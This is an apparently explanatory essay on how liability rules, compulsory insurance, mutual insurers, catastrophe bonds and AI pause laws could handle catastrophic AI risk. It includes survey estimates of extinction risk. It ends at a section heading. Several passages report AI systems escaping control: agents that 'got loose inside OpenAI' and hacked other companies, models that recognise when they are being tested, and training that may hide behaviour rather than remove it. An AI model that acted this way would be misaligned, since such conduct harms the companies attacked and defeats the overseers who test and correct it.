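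Many insurers cover AI unintentionally until they add exclusions. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies that neither include nor exclude AI. The estimate comes from a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and would gain if businesses decided their ordinary policies were not enough.

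AIUC, one of several new specialists in AI insurance, covers customers for up to $50 million each if they meet its safety standard and pass quarterly tests. Armilla offers up to $25 million. Munich Re, a much larger company, pays out if an AI system's performance falls below an agreed level. Testudo began selling cover in January 2026 to businesses that use generative AI. These policies are useful to a company worried about a chatbot's mistakes, but the cover is tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe.

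Insurers hesitate partly because they have little data on past losses and can't see how their customers use AI. They also worry that many customers will claim at once. An insurer can cope with 1,000 house fires because they happen at different times and for different reasons. If 1,000 businesses rely on the same faulty AI model and each has a $25 million policy, the insurers could owe $25 billion for one mistake.

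Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May that such worries would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. They may be right about everyday losses, but even if the largest specialist policy grew a hundredfold, it would cover only $5 billion.

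The federal government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes preparing insurers for severe AI risks by requiring similar estimates.

### Strict liability with a limit

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making insurance easier to buy by limiting what it must cover. The proposal applies to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers would define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure or threat (such as biological weapons), or what the AI damaged (such as the power grid). A near miss that did only $10 million of damage might qualify.

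The developer's liability would be strict and exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer, not against a company that adapted or hosted the model. If the attack in the worm example was large enough to count, the bakery owner would not have to fight over which of three companies to blame. Exclusive liability would also stop one accident from producing claims on several companies' policies, which should let insurers offer each developer more cover. But a company that weakened a model's safeguards would have less to fear from lawsuits. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as AI systems act more independently of the people who use them.

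The developer's insurance would pay up to a cap, and the developer would owe nothing beyond it. Trout does not fix the amount, but suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful. Victims would bear any loss above the cap unless the government paid.

Trout answers the objection that a liability cap favours developers by pointing out that a developer's assets already limit what anyone can collect from it. For a start-up with $5 billion, a $200 billion cap with compulsory insurance would raise the amount at stake fortyfold. The argument is good for start-ups but weaker for the richest companies, because a company with $400 billion in assets would owe half as much for the worst accidents as it does now.

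Trout's claim that larger caps would not make AI safer is also doubtful for the largest harms. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a million deaths by a tenth of a percentage point. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, the precaution prevents $14.2 billion of expected harm a year. Under a $200 billion cap, the developer would save only $200 million a year in premiums, so it would not take the precaution. Trout's claim holds only if developers have no such precautions left to take.

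The most serious practical problem is the limit on how much insurance one company could buy, which Trout later estimated at about $20 billion, a tenth of the suggested cap. Several proposals would fill the gap with layers of cover. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) would combine compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the rare extreme ones. AIUC's report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), models its plan on the American nuclear industry. Private insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would cover losses up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover the rest. In return, the government could set conditions. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

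A government layer of insurance can help compensate more victims, but does little to make developers careful unless the price they pay for it depends on risk. Its advocates also include companies that would benefit from it. The report's 37 co-authors came from AIUC, from insurers and brokers such as QBE and Aon, and from organisations including Anthropic and OpenAI. But they warned that the federal terrorism insurance programme works as a subsidy, so they would use taxpayers' money only after the industry's own.

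### An insurer owned by the developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city's wooden houses kept burning down. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and improved the firefighters' equipment (Trout, Dattani and Kvist, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*). In September 2026, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani) proposed a similar mutual for frontier AI developers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's accidents, and pay for shared research.

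All three authors have a stake in this market. Kvist is AIUC's chief executive and co-founder, and Dattani is on its founding team, according to Fortune (2025). Trout is a research fellow there, but finished the research behind the January article before joining and without the company's funding.

A mutual insurer would charge its members premiums based on their riskiness and level of activity, and would pay when a member owed damages for a catastrophe. It could pay no more than it had collected, borrowed or recovered from reinsurers.

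A mutual insurer owned by the developers would pay for some research that no single developer would. Suppose five developers each have $40 billion of cover, and the $600 million research programme would reveal a fault that all their systems share. One developer would save $400 million in premiums, so it would not pay for the research alone. The mutual would expect to save $2 billion in claims, so it would pay for the research, at a cost of $120 million per member. Competing insurers might each wait for another to pay, which is one reason Trout prefers a single specialised insurer.

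A mutual with five members would be a poor way to spread the cost. If each paid $800 million a year, the fund would have $8 billion after two years, and a $40 billion claim would bankrupt it. To cover such a claim, it would need reinsurance or the right to demand more money from its members after a disaster. Trout agrees that pooling does little for rare, enormous losses, and thinks the main benefit of a mutual is that an insurer with a lot to lose will study the risk and inspect its members.

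Large companies might prefer to insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive that actually held $40 billion would give its parent the same reason to buy monitoring as an outside insurer would. But the parent would still rely on its own estimate of the risk. If it believed that monitoring would cut the risk by half a percentage point rather than one point, it would expect to save only $200 million and would not buy it. Trout would therefore require cover only for catastrophes and would not let a captive meet the requirement.

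The developers might also use the mutual to collude, by agreeing on undemanding safety standards or writing rules that only the biggest companies could afford to follow. Trout responds to the first worry that all members would help pay for each other's accidents and no single member would control the board. On the second, Trout notes that American law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law (the rules against anticompetitive behaviour) but does not let them organise a boycott, so the mutual could not arbitrarily keep a company out.

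These protections are limited because members gain from strict standards only to the extent that they expect to pay for accidents. They might set strict standards to prevent a $10 billion cyberattack but lax ones for a pandemic that would bankrupt them all. A government regulator would have to set the standards for the worst cases. If developers refused to form a mutual, Trout would consider making cover compulsory and pushing insurers into a joint company to provide it.

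### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would raise the money from the industry after a disaster. If a frontier developer owed more damages than it could pay, its competitors would have to cover the rest. Their shares would depend on how risky they were, as judged by a formula that might include their computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman borrows the idea from the state funds that pay the customers of failed insurance companies.

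Suppose the start-up in the earlier example has four equally risky rivals. If it caused $100 billion of harm and could pay almost nothing, each rival would owe about $25 billion. Each percentage point of the start-up's yearly risk would therefore cost each rival $250 million a year. No rival would gain by paying $300 million for the start-up's monitoring alone, but two could split the bill and save a net $100 million each. Three could share the $600 million for research and save a net $50 million each. Together, the rivals would take into account the whole $1 billion benefit of each precaution, unlike the start-up with $40 billion of insurance.

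The start-up might become more reckless if it knew that others would pay. Friedman would usually require it to use up its own money first, which matters a great deal to Google but not to a start-up with nothing to lose. A better reply is that the start-up already had little reason to be careful. Its victims now bear the losses it can't pay, and they can't inspect its safety work or threaten to stop doing business with it. Its competitors could do more, though they would have to find out what was happening inside a company that keeps secrets from them.

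Friedman considers having rivals start paying before the developer goes bankrupt, because bankruptcy might interrupt important safety work or let a less careful company buy the developer's technology. The rivals' money could then be a loan. But paying early would weaken the best protection against recklessness, and a developer might expect officials to rescue it.

The rivals would also have to cooperate, and they could use that cooperation as a cover for fixing prices or slowing competition in ways that hurt customers. Friedman thinks courts would allow genuine safety agreements but proposes an antitrust exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would have to cover only the sharing of safety methods and inspections, not prices.

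The formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a company is, so a developer that monitored its systems well could owe as much as one that did not. Weil finds the same fault in a tax on AI.

Unless lawmakers added a cap, payments would be limited only by what the industry could afford. For a million deaths, each of the four rivals would owe more than $3.5 trillion, and all of them would go bankrupt. The scheme also takes effect only after a court holds the first developer liable, so it would not help a victim who could not trace the harm to a developer.

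### Catastrophe bonds and cash bonds

Insurers already pass on some of the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI developers. A developer would set up a separate legal entity funded by investors such as hedge funds. The entity would keep the money in safe assets while the developer paid the investors a yearly fee, known as a coupon. If a defined disaster occurred, some or all of the money would go towards the damages and the investors would lose it.

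How well the bond works depends heavily on how it defines a disaster. If it paid only after a court awarded damages, payment would be accurate but slow. If it paid when an AI did something measurable, such as gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, payment would be fast, but the event might not be a catastrophe. The bond could instead pay when AI-related losses across the industry passed a certain total, but then each developer would have less reason to prevent its own accidents. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two options by setting money aside when a measurable event happens and releasing it when a court confirms liability.

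Investors would want a high return because nobody knows how likely a payout is. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a coupon of 10% to 14%, which is the expected loss plus four to six times that amount. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

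The high price would give the start-up a stronger reason to reduce risk. Suppose the start-up covered $40 billion this way, and investors could see exactly how much each precaution reduced the risk. By the same formula, cutting the risk by one percentage point would cut the coupon by five to seven points, or $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year. The start-up would then pay for the research as well as the monitoring. But at a 2% risk the coupon would be at least $4 billion a year, five times the accurate premium, which would keep many worthwhile systems off the market.

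Investors could not see this so clearly in practice. AI Frontiers would tie the coupon to an independent index of each developer's safety practices, but someone would first have to create that index. An AI disaster might also crash the stock market, and investors dislike losing money on their bonds and shares at the same time. AI Frontiers replies that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, and that a lack of buyers for the bond would at least be a warning that the risk was larger than people thought. That warning would be useful to a regulator who could stop the release, but the victims would still have no cover.

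A cash bond is a deposit that the developer pays before releasing a system and gets back after a set period if nobody has won damages. With a $40 billion deposit, the developer would expect to save $400 million for each percentage point of risk it removed, the same as with accurately priced insurance. Nobody would have to set a premium, and moral hazard would not arise because no insurer would bear the developer's losses.

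However, nobody would correct a developer that wrongly thought its system was safe. The deposit would also cost the start-up $2.4 billion a year if the money could earn 10% in the business but only 4% in a government account. That is twice what an accurate insurer would charge the start-up if it took no precautions. Google could afford the deposit more easily than a start-up with a safer model. The government could accept a bank's guarantee instead of cash, but the bank would then bear the risk and have to judge the developer's safety, much as an insurer does.

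Someone would also have to decide when to return the deposit. A stolen model might be used years later, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back. A short holding period would miss these harms, and a long one would make the deposit still more expensive.

### Losses above the limit

When a scheme has a fixed limit, victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it. The table shows how many deaths some of the sums would cover at $14.2 million each.

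| Cover | Amount | Deaths it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's largest policy | $50 million | 3 |
| OpenAI's reported insurance, 2025 | $300 million | 21 |
| First AI catastrophe bonds, upper estimate | $500 million | 35 |
| AI catastrophe bonds after several years, upper estimate | $5 billion | 350 |
| Trout's suggested ceiling for a cap | $200 billion | 14,000 |

The limits matter less for prevention than for compensation if the same precautions help against both smaller and larger accidents. The start-up's monitoring cut the risk of the full $100 billion loss, although the insurer would have covered less than half of it.

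An insurer would never pay a claim after human extinction, so an accurate premium would include nothing for that risk. If half of the disasters that monitoring prevents were extinctions, monitoring would save the start-up only $200 million a year in premiums, and the start-up would stop buying it. Bondholders and rival developers would not have to pay after an extinction either, so they would have no financial reason to guard against it.

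Insurance can therefore reduce the risk of extinction only through the price and conditions it imposes beforehand. An insurer might require monitoring to prevent ordinary accidents, which would also make extinction less likely. Competitors could undercut an insurer that charged extra for the risk of extinction, so the government would have to impose that charge, as in Trout's plan for a state indemnity with a risk-based fee. Another approach would be to pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk.

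## Why advocates of a pause doubt that any liability rule is enough

In 2023, Nate Soares considered what it would mean for AI developers to pay everyone in advance for the risk of catastrophe, which he called "apocalypse insurance". Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000 to ensure that powerful AI benefits humanity. MIRI now wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans at every mental task. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Soares has stopped adding to his retirement savings and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

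### Apocalypse insurance

Soares thinks that even someone who wants as little government as possible can agree that a man whose factory fills his neighbour's house with lead dust should pay for the harm. If the factory could do more damage than he could pay for, he should have to buy insurance. Otherwise he keeps the profits in good years and his neighbours bear the losses in a bad one. Soares considers this a kind of theft, even before anything goes wrong.

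AI developers impose a risk of human extinction on everybody, but ordinary insurance would not help, because no insurer would ever have to pay the claim. Soares therefore argues that developers should pay the people at risk in advance, giving each person enough that they would rather have both the money and the risk than neither. He compares this to aeroplanes, which have a small chance of crashing into the houses they fly over. In principle, airlines owe the people in those houses a very small sum, and having to pay it would encourage airlines to make planes safer.

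Soares does not name a price, but multiplying the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life by the eight billion people alive now gives a rough one of $114 quadrillion.

| Chance of killing everyone | Payment to each person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $14.20 | $114 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $142 | $1.1 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14,200 | $114 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | $1.42 million | $11.4 quadrillion |

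OpenAI's entire annualised revenue of $50 billion would cover a risk of only about one in 2.3 million. The American figure is probably too high for a world where most people are much poorer than Americans, but even at a hundredth of that figure, a one-in-a-thousand risk would cost $1.1 trillion. Soares would charge far more, because he also counts everything that future generations might achieve. If the risk is anywhere near as large as he thinks, no developer could pay, and all of them would have to stop.

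Soares's readers found many problems with this. People estimate the probabilities differently, and nobody has data on past extinctions from which to calculate a premium. Someone with $50 million might refuse any sum for a serious risk of death, so if everyone had to consent, one rich person could veto the whole industry. Another reader asked who would jail a researcher who refused to pay, since whoever did so would in effect be a government. A reader sympathetic to libertarianism disliked punishing people for harm that officials only expected them to cause, because officials could abuse that power against harmless activities.

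One reply was that a company could promise to pay its premium out of future gains. A developer that planned to keep 10% of the universe's resources and give humanity 90% could offer 91% instead and call the extra 1% its premium. If the developer succeeded, the extra 1% would be worth more than any cash payment, but the promise would make nobody safer today. However, rules that barred such promises might stop a company from building a system with a 99% chance of creating a paradise because of a 0.38% chance of destroying the world.

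Soares answered that he wanted to show that a society that lets companies build such systems with current knowledge is doing something very wrong, even by the standards of people who dislike regulation. He was not proposing a policy. He would prefer developers to pay or stop voluntarily, but he does not expect that, so he wants states to agree on and enforce a worldwide shutdown. He calls this a last resort, and he spent years on technical research partly because he doubted that governments would manage it.

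The objections are good reasons not to try collecting the premiums. They weaken his complaint less, because someone can owe money even if nobody can work out how to pay it. But the complaint depends on the size of the risk. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, the bill would be $114 million, less than a day's revenue for OpenAI.

### Why lawsuits might not stop a developer

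MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade (*The Problem*, 2024). Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explained part of the reasoning to a Canadian parliamentary committee in November 2025. He said developers grow AI models by trial and error instead of writing them line by line like ordinary software, and have little idea what is going on inside them, so the models often do things nobody wanted (House of Commons of Canada, *ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2025). Bourgon thinks liability "can be a useful tool" for the systems that come before superintelligence, but he told the committee that it would not remove "the incentives for racing for superintelligence" (openparliament.ca).

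Nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil agrees, so he wants courts to charge developers for that risk after near misses. Some groups that want strict limits on AI also want liability, including the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. It now asks for strict liability when the most powerful models cause catastrophic harm (Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*). Without something like Weil's punitive damages, such a rule would not charge developers for the risk of extinction.

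A developer that expects enormous gains may also accept the risk of ruin. Suppose a company worth $300 billion thinks a new system has a 20% chance of making it worth $5 trillion, a 10% chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts it, and a 70% chance of making no difference. If it releases the system, its expected value is

0.2 × $5 trillion + 0.7 × $300 billion = $1.21 trillion,

which is four times its present value. Larger damages would not change the decision, because the disaster already costs the company everything it has. It would release the system even if the only alternative to success were disaster, since a 20% chance of $5 trillion is worth $1 trillion.

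Competition makes the problem worse. PauseAI, a campaign group, describes the companies as "locked in a race to the bottom", sacrificing safety to get ahead. The campaigner Holly Elmore scorns developers who say that China or their competitors leave them no choice. In *Holly's basilisk*, she argues that a company that makes this excuse will never behave much better than its worst rival.

Overconfidence about safety would have the same effect as greed. An insurer could correct for it by charging for the risk the company ignored, but the premium would have to be very large. In the example, going ahead is worth $910 billion to the company, so a premium of $1 billion would not deter it.

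The advocates of a pause also doubt that warnings will come in time. They share the worry Filan raised with Weil, that a very capable system might behave well until nobody could stop it. Bourgon told the committee that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not mean much. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, told the same committee in December 2025 that developers are trying to automate AI research, and that by the time an AI is good enough to build better AIs it may be too late to intervene (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, 2025).

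The events of 2026 are partly evidence against this argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026) describes how agents got loose inside OpenAI in May and began hacking other companies in July. The agents did not wait until they were powerful enough to win. Weil and Hanson both predicted near misses before a disaster, and this looks like one. But Hugging Face chose not to sue, and OpenAI did not tell the public until the end of July. Developers will also train their models not to do it again, and it may be hard to tell whether the training removed the behaviour or only made it less visible. Andrea Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

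A liability rule in one country does not stop a company in another, and if the companies that obey it slow down, others may overtake them. Yudkowsky's qualified support for Hanson's damages formula depended on governments enforcing it worldwide. The same argument applies to a pause in one country, as Bourgon acknowledges. He says that one developer slowing down because it thinks the risk is too great does little to stop others from building the same system, so he wants an international agreement.

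Leahy's model for a treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually ratified it. His colleague Gabriel Alfour thinks a country would benefit from stopping even if others did not, because no country could control a superintelligence and any country that built one would endanger its own security. A government that believed this would need little persuading to sign a treaty, but the governments and companies trying to build more powerful AI presumably do not believe it.

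A treaty could require every country to adopt strict liability instead of a pause, so the need for international agreement does not by itself favour a pause. But a pause might be easier to verify. Bourgon points out that the AI race depends on extremely specialised chips and enormous data centres, which governments can restrict. It would be harder to check from abroad whether another country's courts were making its developers pay damages.

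Courts may also be too slow. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows down, and that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause, or at least a much slower pace, within six to twelve months. A lawsuit that began now and lasted three years would end in December 2029. Liability can deter a company long before any judgment, but only if the company cares about what it might owe in 2029. A company that expects to have superintelligence by then may assume that it will be able to pay almost any damages, or that nobody will be able to claim them.

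Legislatures are slow too, and treaties are often slower. Jurkovic is most hopeful about persuading companies to slow down without government involvement and about lobbying California. He would turn to Congress or the White House if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

### When compulsory insurance amounts to a ban

An insurance rule bans any developer that can neither buy the required cover nor put up the money itself. It can also amount to a ban when cover costs more than the system earns. Suppose a developer must carry $100 billion of cover, and its insurer thinks there is a 2% chance each year of having to pay all of it. A fair premium would be $2 billion a year. An insurer that did not trust its own estimate might charge six times as much, or $12 billion. A system that earned $5 billion a year would stay in use at the lower premium but not at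 the higher one.

The same rule could shut down a useful system and permit a disastrous one. If the system could do at most $100 billion of damage, the higher premium is a mistake, because society loses $5 billion a year in benefits to avoid $2 billion in expected harm. But suppose the system also has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of killing everyone. The expected loss from that risk alone is $1.1 trillion a year, so even the higher premium is far too low, and a developer earning $20 billion from the system would pay it and keep operating.

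Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, at first thought Hanson's rule would be nearly a total ban, but later decided it would be a modest improvement on any pause that was likely to happen. In 2023 he proposed requiring the most ambitious developers everywhere to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He expected insurers to study the risks more carefully than politicians or industry committees would. He also thought an insurance rule was less likely than a pause to protect established companies from competition or to block a good technology permanently.

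McCluskey guessed that liability would give developers only about a tenth of the ideal incentive, since nobody could pay for the worst outcomes. He still thought it would affect the companies that worried him most, those that were overconfident about safety but cared about the cost of medium-sized accidents. He was not very concerned that a developer would knowingly release a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone. An overconfident developer's insurer might see a 5% chance of a minor war where McCluskey saw a 5% chance of extinction, and charge enough to make the developer more careful.

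He also guessed at what would happen if countries agreed on such a rule.

| Outcome | McCluskey's estimate |
|---|---|
| Insurers refuse to sell cover, and AI that can do everything people can do is permanently banned | 5% |
| Companies delay large training runs, but start-ups find ways around the definition of risky AI | 55% |
| Developers slow down by a year or two and do more safety research | 10% |
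| Only a few large companies can afford the insurance | 10% |
| The rule has little effect | 20% |

He thought the insurance rule had a 60% chance of turning into some kind of ban, usually a leaky one that would give safety researchers one to five more years. In the outcome he hoped for, insurers would at first ask more than $10 billion for a policy, and within 18 months would sell several for $3 billion each. He gave the rule only a 5% chance of bringing an important safety benefit, but considered that a lot because humanity's position was so precarious.

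McCluskey shared the pause campaigners' worry about enforcement. Some countries might allow disreputable insurers to sell policies that would never pay, a problem a simple ban does not have. His rule also requires someone to define which AI needs insurance, and a pause requires much the same definition.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill, introduced in September 2026, would apply to developers regardless of their ability to pay, so a company with $400 billion would have to obey it just as a start-up would. The government could enforce it before anyone got hurt. The bill would prohibit superintelligence, halt advanced development until there are clear rules, outlaw a list of "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

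Alfour recommended a similar combination to the Canadian committee. He would prohibit superintelligence and regulate the abilities and equipment that could lead to it. Data centres are good for the economy, and armed forces want AI that can hack, so he thinks countries would have to restrict them together, so that none gives up these benefits while others forge ahead. AI that can do AI research without supervision has fewer other uses, which makes it easier to restrict. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI would be a priority in the next Congress.

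The bill's definition of superintelligence is wider than Bourgon's because it includes AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks. He wants to stop only the race to AI that exceeds humans in every way, and would keep today's chatbots, self-driving cars and drug discovery tools. Depending on what counts as a broad range of tasks, the bill could apply to models that companies already sell. A narrow definition would be easier to evade, because a developer could keep its system slightly below the limit or claim to have done so.

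The bill deals with most of the doubts about lawsuits, but not the one about other countries. Developers abroad, including any set up by American companies, could continue unless the government negotiated something like the treaty that Bourgon and Leahy want. American courts would still have to decide what the difficult words mean, as they do in tort law, although a regulator could stop a project in the meantime.

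### The case against a pause

In *AI pause regs look risky* (2026), Hanson objects to a pause and thinks the word itself is misleading. People have little reason to expect dramatic progress in controlling AI soon, so a rule that lasted until regulators stopped worrying could last a very long time.

Hanson also expects the rule to spread. By his estimate, the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. A regulator that started with a few companies in the United States and China would soon have to watch many more firms and countries, and eventually ordinary computers as well as specialised chips. He sees no clear line between AI and other software, and notes that agencies tend to expand anyway.

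Hanson thinks that limiting only the most powerful AI systems at any time would not keep regulators' job small, because the longer the rules held those systems back, the more people would become able to build something equally powerful. The regulator would in effect need to be a world government, and countries have mostly given global bodies the power to criticize rather than compel. When one reader pointed out that countries have largely controlled nuclear weapons without a world government, Hanson replied that the materials for a nuclear weapon were much harder to get than those for AI.

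Another reader, a machine-learning engineer, thought a pause would fail even sooner, because researchers have more ideas for making training efficient than they have had time to try. They would try them during the pause and need far fewer chips afterwards. But a reader of *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a summary of the economist's argument, preferred an international pause to detailed rules because it requires less technical competence from governments. It is easier to tell whether a large data centre is training a model than whether the model is safe. That advantage would shrink if Hanson is right about costs, since dangerous training would no longer need a large data centre.

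Hanson's last objection is that people learn to control things by trying to control examples of them, and a pause would remove the examples. Some people who support a pause in principle want to wait for a similar reason. *AI pause the case for ASAP* reports that they hope a later pause would give researchers more advanced AI to help with safety work, and fear that stopping now would use up political support, but it finds these arguments very questionable. A reader of Hanson's post argued that a pause could help without any brilliant discoveries, because nearly half the risk comes from foolish mistakes that companies make in a hurry. If, as Hanson believes, nobody is close to knowing how to control very powerful AI, that is a reason not to build it as well as a reason to expect a long pause.

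The longer the pause lasts, the more people would lose in the meantime. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* compares a temporary halt that governments keep extending with Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Katja Grace, who supports stopping dangerous AI soon, finds it hard to believe that humanity would forget to restart something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again (Grace 2026, *Live disagreements with people around me*). She thinks the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little.

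Whether she is right about the downside of a pause depends on how much it would reduce the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would soon prevent a tenth of these deaths, so each year of delay would mean six million more. When we count only people alive now, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, because that share of eight billion people is six million. A 100-year pause would have to reduce it by about 7.5 points. People who give equal weight to future generations would accept much longer delays. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that a delay of more than 10 million years might be justified if it reduced the risk by a single point.

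Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify an unreliable and damaging solution. But he thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon, and he would see great value in a successful AI civilisation even if it had no humans in it. Most advocates of a pause disagree with him on both points.

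## Whether anyone can estimate the risk well enough to charge for it

Hanson and Soares disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone, but a court or agency would need to estimate that probability to charge developers for the risk. In Weil's clinical trial example, the jury puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.2%. The charge is that chance multiplied by the loss, so if the estimate is 100 times too high, the charge will be too.

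| Estimated chance | Charge | Award to each of 100 participants | Ratio to the $10 million of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | $20 million | $200,000 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $20 million | 200 to 1 |
| 20% | $200 billion | $2 billion | 20,000 to 1 |

The smallest charge is the only one with a single-digit ratio, and a large developer would hardly notice it. The largest charge is ten times the most insurance that Trout thinks one company could buy.

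### How far the estimates differ

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. Hadshar wrote about the AI results with the institute. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey that 2,778 AI researchers answered. The institute's newest figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a panel that answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

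Several people who build AI have also given personal estimates. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman lists three in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), though he thinks such fears are widely exaggerated. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, gives a fourth.

| Date | Who | Outcome | Time limit | Estimate |
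|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.13% |
| 2022 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 2026 | Experts, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| 2026 | Experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
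| 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| 2026 | Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| 2026 | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| 2026 | Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70%, reportedly |

The figures for groups are medians. The superforecasters gave their 0.38% before the release of ChatGPT, so that figure is poor evidence of what good forecasters think now. The experts of 2026 were different people from those of 2022 and gave separate answers for slow and rapid progress, so the two sets of figures don't show that experts have become less worried. Slow progress meant that AI remained a capable assistant, and rapid progress meant that by 2030 it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical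 work. Some of the disagreement should therefore shrink as people see how fast AI improves.

The four individuals chose to speak publicly, so their views may not represent those of their colleagues. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) reports that Hubinger also said current risks are low, so a jury judging a system already on sale might reasonably estimate a risk far below most of the figures in the table.

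Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions. Researchers asked about human extinction or similar disempowerment from any advance in AI gave a median of 5%. Those asked only about cases where people could not control the AI gave a median of 10%, although the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the wider one.

In another study, researchers told people that their chance of being killed by lightning was 1 in 300,000, then asked them for the chance of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who saw a different version. An effect that large would cut a $200 billion charge to about $200,000.

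AI Impacts doubts that many of its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny probability. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's objection that the survey's framing favoured existential risk. But the median was also 5% among researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of such AI. AI Impacts considers the answers good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

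Experts also use the word "catastrophic" differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. MIT FutureTech gives the period as 2025 to 2030. The forecasting panel put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. The two results need not conflict, because Noetel's experts rated ten kinds of harm, including damage to property and infrastructure.

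A court could not set a charge from even a perfect answer to these questions, because they concern AI as a whole and a charge has to reflect the risk from one system. Suppose developers release 1,000 major systems this century and each carries an equal share of the risk. The panel's 2% would then be 0.002% per system, and its 10% would be 0.01%. For a $1 trillion loss, the charges would be $20 million and $100 million. But a few very capable systems probably carry most of the risk, and none of these surveys tried to identify them.

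### What a jury, an insurer, a regulator and a pause law would do with a number

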